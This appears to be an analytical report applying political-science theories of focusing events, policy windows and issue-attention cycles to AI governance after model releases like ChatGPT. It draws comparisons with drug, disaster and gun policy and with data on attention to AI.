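# Focusing Events and Policy Windows in AI Governance After Public Model Releases

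## What focusing events and policy windows are

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or shows that harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Oil spills and reactor accidents are the standard examples. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption, and a focusing event is one thing that can open it. Both ideas grew out of research on subjects like health care, transport and natural disasters, decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They bear on whether government builds something that lasts when a new model alarms people, a question that AI releases and incidents have raised repeatedly since then.

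### Streams and windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of the policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy to find out why some subjects never reach the agenda, meaning the subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, while others do. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) explains that Kingdon borrowed his picture of government from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people drift in and out of decisions and only partly understand what those decisions will do.

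In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop as three largely separate streams. The problem stream holds conditions that people have come to see as problems. Statistics and feedback from existing programmes can draw attention to these conditions, but Kingdon thought they were seldom enough. Problems "need a little push", in a phrase that DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, and a disaster can provide it. The policy stream holds worked-out proposals, which experts and officials develop mostly out of public view. The Brookings guide *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and how elected officials read the national mood.

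A policy window opens when the three streams of problems, policies and politics can meet. That can start with a problem, as when a tanker runs aground, or with politics, as when an election puts new people in charge. In AI governance, a change of president can open a window just as a frightening model can, but the difference matters. After an alarming event, officials have a problem and look for something to do about it. After an election, the winners often arrive with a programme and look for problems that justify it, and that programme may well be to remove rules.

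Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that solutions may have to exist before policymakers pay attention to a problem, because attention often lurches to another problem before there is time to consider options from scratch. Suppose an alarming release opens a policy window, and a legislator decides that week that somebody outside the company should test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The legislator will not design a testing regime in a month, but will use whichever bill is already drafted.

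Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone exploits them, because attention moves to another subject, a sympathetic minister leaves office, or nobody has a usable proposal. Kingdon also saw that a window can close because officials have done something and feel they have dealt with the matter. A weak measure can satisfy the demand for a strong one, so company promises announced at the height of an alarm may be a first step towards a law or the reason there is no law. Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window of a space flight, which the crew either catches or waits for again. Hudson notes in *Policy Windows* that this comparison implies that agendas depend on chance as well as on power.

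Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people or organisations that spend time, money or reputation to join a proposal to a problem when a window opens. In Kingdon's account, they also get important people to pay attention and connect both the problem and the proposal to politics. After a disaster, Birkland writes, they usually argue that the event proves a failure of policy, and that their own proposal would have prevented it or made it less harmful. Their opponents have the simpler task of delaying action until the alarm fades and discussion turns to cost. An earlier study, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), found that some groups work to expand an issue after an event and others to contain it.

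### Is a model release a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, whose book *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, wanted a definition that researchers could use for measurement. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, covers events that are sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably call such an event harmful, or say that it reveals possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event virtually simultaneously. Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, since nobody can tell how much attention it will focus until afterwards. In his own work, he looked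 for effects over the following two years.

ChatGPT makes a fair test case.

ChatGPT's release was sudden for most people, but OpenAI had planned it, and developers had been using GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020. Such releases were rare in 2022. They have since become routine, and people outside the industry now treat a new model as an event only if it is visibly much better or does something disturbing.

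A model release can meet the harm criterion in the definition of a focusing event, because revealing possible future harm is enough. But someone has to argue that the release reveals such harm. Birkland's events gain attention when someone can make an obvious case that they show something bad, as with an oiled seabird. A chatbot that writes competent essays is bad news to some teachers and a convenience to their students. People therefore spend much of the time that the policy window is open arguing over whether anything harmful has happened, which is mostly not in dispute after an oil spill.

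The condition that harm be concentrated in one place or community fits model releases worst, because a general-purpose model spreads its possible harms thinly over everybody who uses a computer. Sometimes a community does see itself as in danger, as illustrators did with image generators, and reacts much as a coastal town does after an oil spill. The condition that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time fits well in most cases, since officials usually read the company's announcement along with everyone else. A growing exception is that government testers have examined some models before release, including staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

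Model releases fit even less well with a requirement that the five conditions leave out. Birkland writes that, in the policy literature, a focusing event is outside the control of the main actors in the field, who therefore cannot gain an advantage by planning it in advance. This excludes a protest rally, for example. A company that releases a model chooses the date and the wording, decides how much to publish about the dangers, and can talk to legislators first. An airline has no such choices about a crash. DeLeo and colleagues note that a claim that nobody could have foreseen an event adds to its influence, because it shifts blame from human failure to chance. A company that has published a safety report with its model can hardly make that claim about the dangers the report describes.

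A model release also differs from an accident such as an oil spill in that people want more of the model, and millions may be using it by the time a committee meets to discuss it. This may be the most important difference for what governments do next.

A release is therefore closer to the second of Kingdon's original meanings, a symbol that catches on. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive medical machine that came to stand for rising health costs. People already had a vague sense of the problem, and the scanner made it concrete. Birkland would now drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event because they do not happen at a definable time and place. ChatGPT's release did have a definable date, and it also made concrete something people had vaguely sensed. The standard definition fits incidents much more easily, because they have victims and are not planned announcements. Examples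 include an AI system breaking into a computer network or producing images that humiliate real people.

COVID-19 suggests that a policy window can open even when an event fits the definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues tested the pandemic against Birkland's conditions and found that it was rare and plainly harmful. However, it was not sudden for US policymakers or confined to one area, and officials knew of it before the public did. They conclude that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense, while *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a "prime example" of one. Whichever label is right, Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief programme. These laws paid for tests, treatment and lost income but, on DeLeo and colleagues' reading, included no attempt to change existing policy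 to prevent another such crisis. A model release that only partly meets the definition may likewise lead to plenty of policy activity, so it is useful to examine what kind of activity follows.

DeLeo and colleagues also cite a finding that policy windows tend to open as experience with the same problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. They see no clear line between a focusing event and a fast-moving indicator. AI is a good candidate for this reading, since a law that follows the fifth alarming release may owe as much to the first four.

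### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Kingdon explains how a proposal gets a chance to become policy. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied a pattern that appears over decades, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They called it punctuated equilibrium.

Their explanation starts from limited attention. A government faces thousands of subjects and cannot debate them all, so it leaves most of them to specialists, such as the agency, committee members and interest groups concerned with reactor licensing. These communities can all work at the same time, but Congress and the president can take up only a few prominent subjects at once. While a subject stays with the specialists, policy changes slowly, since any push in one direction tends to provoke a push back. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006),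 in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat. Once a subject reaches the top of government, positive feedback can occur. A politician talks about the subject, the public worries more, and other politicians then see a reason to talk about it too. Under these conditions, a small change in circumstances can produce a large change in policy.

The interaction of image and venue moves a subject from one state to the other. A policy image is people's shared understanding of a subject, part fact and part feeling. While Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, a closed group of specialists ran nuclear policy. When opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage, that monopoly began to collapse. AI has had at least three images since 2022: a danger, a consumer product and a race with China.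 Each seems to call for putting different people in charge, with safety regulators handling a danger, consumer-protection lawyers a faulty product, and defence and trade officials a race.

A venue is a body with authority to decide on a subject, such as a congressional committee, an agency, a state legislature or a court. Campaigners who lose in one venue can try another, a tactic called venue-shopping. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* gives the examples of welfare reform, where American states moved first, and the national tobacco settlement, which grew largely out of legal theories promoted by the attorney general of Mississippi. Both sides can do this. A company that dislikes what the states are doing can ask Congress for pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

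The last piece is institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through the rules of government. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) measured changes in government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades. In each country, activity was jerkier in late stages such as budgets, where many people have to agree, than in early stages, where raising a subject is easy. The paper compares this to an earthquake, in which two plates stick, pressure builds up, and the plates slip all at once. The size of the quake depends far more on the stored pressure than on the immediate trigger.

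The size of a policy response therefore may not match the size of the event. A modest incident may lead to a major statute if pressure has been building for years, while a spectacular one may lead to nothing if that pressure is absent. Friction also explains why hearings are common after an alarm and laws are not.

### The issue-attention cycle

The oldest and gloomiest of these accounts comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that American public attention to a problem follows a regular five-stage course, whatever happens to the problem itself. He called this the issue-attention cycle.

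1. In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events, or something else, makes the public suddenly aware of the evil. It is also confident that somebody can solve it soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, and part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Downs's example was smog, which comes from cars that people want to go on driving.
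4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others suppress the thought, and others are bored. By now another subject is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the subject sits in a kind of twilight, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to have no intrinsically exciting qualities, or to have lost them. AI fits the second condition very well, since the same systems that worry people also save them time. It may fit the first, as long as the visible victims are few. The third is doubtful. Riots faded from the news when they stopped, but AI companies keep releasing new models, and each release could cause new alarm. This suggests that attention to AI will peak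 repeatedly, rather than rise once and go through a long decline as Downs expected. People could also get used to alarming releases and respond less strongly to them.

### Where the theories part

The theories agree that attention will fall. In the usual contrast, Downs expects the problem to go largely unsolved, while Baumgartner and Jones expect a burst of attention to leave new institutions behind. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the new arrangements "remain in place after public and political involvements recede" and often set the terms of policy long afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Downs and Birkland, and cite the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 as a lasting result of the Exxon Valdez spill.

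That contrast is too sharp. Downs wrote that the programmes and bodies created during the alarm "almost always persist", and often have some effect after the public has looked away. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed when he wrote. The government renamed it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Downs doubted whether such bodies ever get enough money and power to solve the problem. Baumgartner and Jones make the stronger claim that a burst can change who holds power over a subject, which gives reformers more reason for hope.

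*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the cost of action before or after government has acted. If the public discovers it before, concern can fade without any law being passed. If the public discovers it after, there is already an agency with staff, a budget and people who depend on it, and it will not close itself because the public has lost interest. For AI, one can check whether the government had already enacted something or was still holding hearings when objections about cost, innovation and foreign competition arrived.

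Peters and Hogwood also tested the cycle using 2,071 cases in which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, sorted by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. So government activity does not usually return to its earlier level, which supports Downs's remark about persistence and Baumgartner and Jones's larger claim. The evidence is rough because it covers a half-century in which the federal government grew in nearly every direction, and because it counts organisational changes without showing what the organisations achieved.

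### What counts as lasting

"Government responded" can mean a press conference or a criminal penalty. A scale with five steps, from weakest to strongest, keeps such outcomes apart.

| Step | What it is | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Officials name a concern or set out principles; nobody has to do anything | Officials stop mentioning it |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies promise certain conduct, such as outside testing | A company drops the promise, usually without penalty |
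| Executive order | A president or governor directs agencies under existing powers | A successor signs a new order |
| Standing body | An office has a task, staff and a budget | Its creator closes it, or a legislature cuts its money |
| Statute with duties and penalties | A law obliges named parties to act, and lets an agency or court punish them | A legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher level of government pre-empts it |

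Each step in the table is generally harder to take than the one above it, and steps that are hard to take are usually hard to reverse, though there are exceptions. An office that a minister created by announcement can be abandoned as easily as a policy speech, while one based on a statute is much safer. A well-staffed office with no legal powers may also change more behaviour than a law that no one enforces.

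In this report, a lasting institution is a law, body or binding duty that is still in force, with any staff or money it needs, after attention has fallen. Surviving a change of government is stronger evidence that it will last, since the new government may not share the concerns that prompted it. Passing a law is therefore only a first step, and its funding matters as much as its text. A measure adopted in late 2026 cannot meet this definition yet, however strong it looks.

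A change of name can make it hard to tell whether an organisation's work has continued. Peters and Hogwood distinguish maintenance, where an organisation carries on with the same task, from succession, where a new one replaces it and deals with similar problems, and from termination, where it is abolished and not replaced. Succession can preserve a function or weaken it without attracting much notice. When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the useful question was whether its task had also changed.

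A law that lasts is not necessarily a good one. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a law passed after an event does not prove that anyone learned from it, as many such laws simply send more money to existing programmes. People who want safety rules need to know what survived because they want those rules to last, and so do people who think frightened legislators write bad rules, because they see the harm in those rules outlasting the fear.

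Five entries are enough to record a case: the event, the attention it drew, its effect on the agenda, the decision that followed, and what remained afterward. The history of American crime policy, which *Essays on Policy Dynamics* uses to illustrate positive feedback, is an example.

| Entry | US crime policy after the 1960s riots |
|---|---|
| Event | Rising crime, and major disorders in many American cities |
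| Attention | More press coverage of crime; more people naming it the country's most important problem |
| Agenda | More congressional hearings on crime and justice |
| Decision | The Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, with a new federal agency to give grants to the states; federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972 |
| What remained | The grant agency closed in 1982, and other offices in the Justice Department took over its work: a succession |

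The entries are listed in a convenient order, which is not evidence of cause. Coverage, public concern and hearings all rose together in the crime case, and Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which caused the others to rise.

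## What earlier focusing events left behind

Political scientists have compared what followed earthquakes, spills, poisonings and shootings in the United States since the 1930s. Their findings give a rough baseline for AI. An event that draws attention usually gets legislators to discuss the subject, but whether a law follows, and whether it does what alarmed people wanted, depends largely on conditions already in place.

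### Earthquakes and hurricanes

In *After Disaster*, Birkland found that different kinds of disaster had very different political results. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanup legislation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results. Birkland argues this was because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised. Few people defend oil spills, but both sides of the nuclear debate could keep their existing views after Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry did set up its own inspection body that year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still exists.

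Earthquakes and hurricanes make a more useful comparison, since both wreck cities but only earthquakes have regularly changed the law. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) matched sixteen laws, programmes and official studies to earthquakes. The 1933 Long Beach earthquake, for example, led California to require stronger school buildings. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the state passed laws on fault zones and hospital safety and created a Seismic Safety Commission. The only hurricane Birkland found with as much influence on state policy was Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992.

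Birkland attributes much of the difference between earthquake and hurricane policy to organised experts. Seismologists founded their own society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were playing down the problem. Structural engineers later joined them, and these groups kept earthquakes on the agenda between disasters. With allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston of California, they won a national earthquake programme in 1977, although no earthquake had just devastated an American city. Birkland traces the programme to several earlier earthquakes, including one in Alaska in 1964 and one in China in 1975. Hurricane experts were fewer and less influential, and a national programme on wind damage, modelled on the earthquake one, came only in 2004.

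Testimony to Congress shows the same contrast. At hearings about a particular earthquake or hurricane, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief. At more general hearings, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the experts, because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways that Birkland also lists. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, which makes people dread it more. Large earthquakes keep hitting California, so one state government gets repeated practice, while hurricanes strike different places along a long coast. Engineers can do a lot to reduce earthquake damage, whereas protection from hurricanes relies on limiting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

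One very large event can make up for some of these disadvantages. Hurricane Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida responded with a stricter code for the south of the state and a catastrophe fund. Birkland also thought that Andrew had made the Federal Emergency Management Agency more professional, but in April 2005 he asked, "is this a long-run change?" Four months later, the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina became a national scandal.

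A disaster can also make action harder. *Defocusing Disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models climate disasters that make people more worried about the climate but also destroy output and use up public money on rebuilding. In such a model, a disaster can slow climate policy. This result is theoretical, and the budget half of the argument has little bearing on AI model releases because they don't destroy infrastructure. It could matter after a cyberattack that was expensive to repair.

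### Thalidomide and a bill that already existed

Scholars of regulation often say that new regulatory laws follow tragedies. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes this as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries bend regulation in their own favor. In the tragedy account, a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, and public outcry pushes politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin mention thalidomide as an example, but they study an earlier law, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

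The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed 105 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) recounts that the maker had no duty to test it for toxicity first. Senate committees had been holding hearings on bills to replace the existing law since December 1933. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) reports that by 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments, but the legislation had stalled. The deaths got it moving again and led Congress to add a rule that a company must show a new drug to be safe before selling it.

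Thalidomide had a similar effect in 1962, though the law matched the event less closely. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. His bill would have weakened drug patents, among other things, but by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of what he wanted. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it that October as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Gaw, in *Drugs that will take little lives*, gives Kelsey the "starring role" in this change of law.

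The amendments required companies to show by controlled studies that a new drug works. They also barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time. The complaint about thalidomide was that it was unsafe, not that it was ineffective, and the 1938 law already let Kelsey hold it back on safety grounds. The effectiveness rule passed because it was already in a bill when the public wanted action on drugs. Kefauver's patent proposals, which were meant to lower prices, had been in the same bill, but a scandal about birth defects did not strengthen the case for them.

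For Americans, thalidomide was mostly a near miss. The harm built up over several years, largely in Europe and Australia, so thalidomide meets the usual definition of a focusing event only if the newspaper story counts as the event.

Officials were also ready to use such openings. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, credits him with documenting how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to expand their influence. People who distrust rules made in alarm can reasonably cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1973 that the effectiveness requirement had more than halved the flow of new drugs, though others have replied that the flow was already falling before 1962.

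| Entry | Thalidomide and US drug law |
|---|---|
| Event | A July 1962 news report that one FDA officer had kept a dangerous drug off the American market |
| Attention | National coverage; President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award within weeks |
| Agenda | Congress returned to a drug bill that a Senate committee had weakened |
| Decision | The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 |
| What remained | The effectiveness rule and prior approval, both still in force, with the FDA to enforce them |

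### Mass shootings and party control

A case like thalidomide cannot show what Congress would have done without the event. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, came closer to showing this by studying events that happen at more or less random times and places. They collected data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, and on 169 mass shootings. A shooting counted if it killed at least four people, did not arise from gang activity or other crime, and was not mainly a family killing. They then compared changes in legislation in states that had a shooting with changes in the other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

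In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Shootings with more deaths led to more bills, as did those with more television coverage. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but the researchers estimate, imprecisely, that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders.

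The results for enacted laws were quite different. Luca and colleagues paid readers to classify each law as loosening or tightening gun restrictions, using summaries that did not name the state or the party in power. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of loosening laws roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools the year after a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland. Shootings had no significant effect on either kind of law in states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, or on tightening laws overall.

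The lack of a significant effect does not prove that there was no effect. The readers disagreed about nearly half of the laws, and the analysis of direction uses only 37 percent of them. After shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures controlled by either party passed more tightening laws, but that finding rests on only eleven cases. The method also cannot detect a national response, because it compares states with one another.

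A newer study, *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings* (Chen and Kappelman 2025), estimated the positions of 14,585 state legislators from their votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022. On average, a mass shooting in a legislator's own district did not change how that legislator voted. Together, the two studies suggest that a shooting gives people who already hold power a reason to act on views they already had. If the same is true of AI, an alarming incident could just as easily help those who want fewer rules, for instance by strengthening the argument that America must build faster than its rivals.

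### How long agencies and laws last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period, contrary to the common claim that government agencies never die. That is 59 percent, although the article gives the figure as 62. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found far fewer closures, partly because its sample left out agencies that were created and closed between its two survey dates.

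Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it or if its name, location and functions all changed. The work of these agencies often continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties.

Politics predicted agency closures well. In any given year, the risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, and more than three times as high when full control of government had passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Having a separate line in the budget, Lewis's rough measure of size, made no clear difference.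 By these figures, an AI office created by executive order is in a weak position when a president of the other party inherits it.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that agencies do not become steadily safer from closure as they age. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning about it, which takes time. A quiet first year or two is therefore poor evidence that a new agency is secure.

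Laws are also vulnerable in their early years. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said on Matt Grossmann's podcast *The Science of Politics* that programmes are most at risk in their first decade. He cited a study in which a young programme had about a 1 percent chance of termination each year, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either termination or substantial change. About 15 percent were terminated within twenty years. Programmes therefore seem to last longer than agencies, which fits Lewis's finding that functions often move when an office closes. Patashnik also cited evidence that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed on one party's votes than a bipartisan law with the same total vote.

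Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines which reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines lasted. He argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and change the politics of the subject. After airline deregulation, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed in 1985, so no agency was left to bring the old controls back. On a podcast, Patashnik added that a reform is safer when businesses have made investments that depend on it and are hard to undo. Organised groups with a stake in a law protect it better than broad public support at the time it passes.

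Safety rules do badly on most of these tests. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the reforms in Patashnik's book as serving the general public and lacking powerful backers. Patashnik gives the example of public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. They may do a great deal of good, but few of the people they protect will ever notice. A rule on testing frontier models would probably also go unnoticed by most of the people it protected, while a handful of companies would know exactly what it cost them.

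Laws can also survive while losing important parts. In *Healthy change* (Watson Institute, 2016), Patashnik predicted that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, would escape outright repeal but remain open to erosion. The law is still in force, but Congress later repealed its tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to restrain costs. Economists who helped design the law had thought such measures the most important for controlling spending.

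### Narrative numbing

All of this assumes that alarming events still get public attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that they now get less because of political polarisation and the flood of information and misinformation during COVID-19. The paper argues that these also made it harder for advocates to tell a story about what an event meant.

A study used Google search data to follow a year of public interest in each of eighteen hurricanes, six from before the pandemic, six during it and six after. It found significantly less interest in the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than in those before it.

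Six storms are a small sample for such a broad claim. Strong hurricanes attract far more attention than weak ones that do the same damage, so choosing six different storms could change the result. People may also have shifted some of their searches from Google to social media. Even if interest did fall, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that conflicting stories were the cause. The study also measured searches, not hearings or laws, and in Birkland's comparison hurricanes had changed policy less often than earthquakes long before the pandemic. Repeated earthquakes had a different result in California, where legislators were still passing new earthquake laws nearly sixty years after the Long Beach earthquake.

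## How attention to AI has been counted

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they count things that tend to come with it, such as web searches, news articles, poll answers, witnesses at hearings and bills that contain the words "artificial intelligence". These counts cover different people at different stages, from members of the public searching the web to legislators writing bills. Most of the counts rose steeply in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

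Many of the figures come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts federal bills and mentions of AI in legislatures up to 2024, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts hearing witnesses and federal rules up to 2025. The figures on public concern come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults.

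| Count | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022) | 52% | 50% (2025) | Pew |
| Legislative sittings that mention AI, in 75 countries and territories | under 210 (2016) | 1,557 | 1,889 (2024) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | under 90 (2022) | 171 | 221 (2024) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
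| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 | 102 (2025) | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Federal regulations that mention AI | 1 (2016) | 25 | 58 (2025) | Stanford HAI, 2026; 2023 figure from the 2025 edition |

### Searches, news and worry

Search data arrive fastest and are the hardest to interpret. Google Trends, the usual source, reports a term's share of all searches in a place rather than the number of searches, and scales it so that the highest point in the chosen period equals 100. A new peak therefore lowers every earlier value. The meaning of a search also changes. People who typed "ChatGPT" in December 2022 were probably curious about it, while people who type it now are probably trying to open it. Wikipedia publishes actual page views, and its article on ChatGPT was the most-read page on the English-language site in 2023, with more than 49 million views, which shows great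 interest but not whether the readers were alarmed.

News counts usually depend on keywords, which can be badly misleading. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI. After reading them, the researchers kept only the 74 that were really about AI, less than a quarter of the keyword count. One rejected article, on defence research, named AI once in a list of important fields. The error can also grow over time, because writers mention a technology in passing more often as it becomes ordinary.

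The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, mostly because of pieces about short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. No politician wrote about long-term risks such as human extinction, and nine of the politicians' articles were not about risk at all. Academics did more than politicians or companies to define AI as a problem in Kingdon's sense, at least in Swedish newspapers.

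The sample is small, though, and one mathematician wrote four of its eleven articles on long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues divided the articles among three readers, so they did not test whether two readers would classify the same article alike. The content of opinion pages also depends on which writers editors choose to publish.

Polls measure worry more directly. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, rose to 52 percent by August 2023, and has stayed close to that since. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that optimism and nervousness about AI had both increased worldwide during 2025.

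Concern about a subject differs from salience, which is whether people rank it among the most important subjects. Someone can worry about AI when a pollster mentions it and still vote based on food prices. Gallup measures salience by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2023, a majority told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but around 1 percent or less of answers to Gallup mentioned advancing technology. In the 1960s, by contrast, many Americans named crime as the top problem.

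A legislator is unlikely to lose many votes by ignoring a worry that half of voters share but almost none rank first. Low salience also gives specialists and organised groups more influence over the issue. So widespread concern in a poll is weak evidence that a policy window for a major law is open.

### Mentions in legislatures

Stanford HAI's 2025 report counts a legislative sitting once if anyone mentions artificial intelligence, so a single remark counts the same as a day-long debate. In 2024 Spain had the most such sittings, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. The ranking probably reflects how often parliaments meet and how fully they publish their proceedings, as well as how interested they are in AI. Countries whose legislators mention AI more often generally pass more AI laws, but Belgium, Portugal and Russia are exceptions.

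In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied legislators' speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's Parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mainly by ethics and regulation. But members of the US Congress emphasised defence, Singaporean legislators economic innovation and workers' skills, and members of the European Parliament ethical governance. Swiss legislators said comparatively little about AI, and most of it concerned regulation.

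The same product therefore reached four legislatures, each with a different policy image of AI. If officials in Singapore already think of AI as a question of skills, an alarming release may lead to more money for training. The release would still show up as a surge in attention.

In the United States, part of the rise in attention came before ChatGPT. The AI Index (2021) called the Congress of 2019 and 2020 the most AI-focused in history. Mentions of AI in its legislation, committee reports and research reports had more than tripled from the previous Congress. The AI Index counted 70 committee reports on AI in those two years. Figures in Stanford HAI's 2025 report imply 74 mentions in 2021 and 2022, then 136 in 2023 and 2024. The two editions may have counted differently, but together they suggest that attention rose, paused, and rose again after ChatGPT's release.

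### Hearings

The AI Index counts witnesses at AI hearings rather than the hearings themselves, so a hearing with eight witnesses counts twice as much as one with four. It also leaves out meetings that were not formal hearings, such as the closed AI forums that Senate leaders held with company executives, researchers and campaigners in late 2023.

The mix of witnesses has changed as their number has grown. Between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, while the share of government officials fell from 35 to 10 percent and that of academics from 26 to 15 percent. The 2026 report describes industry as the largest group, although a catch-all category that includes nonprofits is slightly larger, at 38 percent. More attention has brought in more campaigners, but it has also given companies many more chances to tell Congress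 what AI is and what to do about it, and a count of witnesses does not distinguish between the two.

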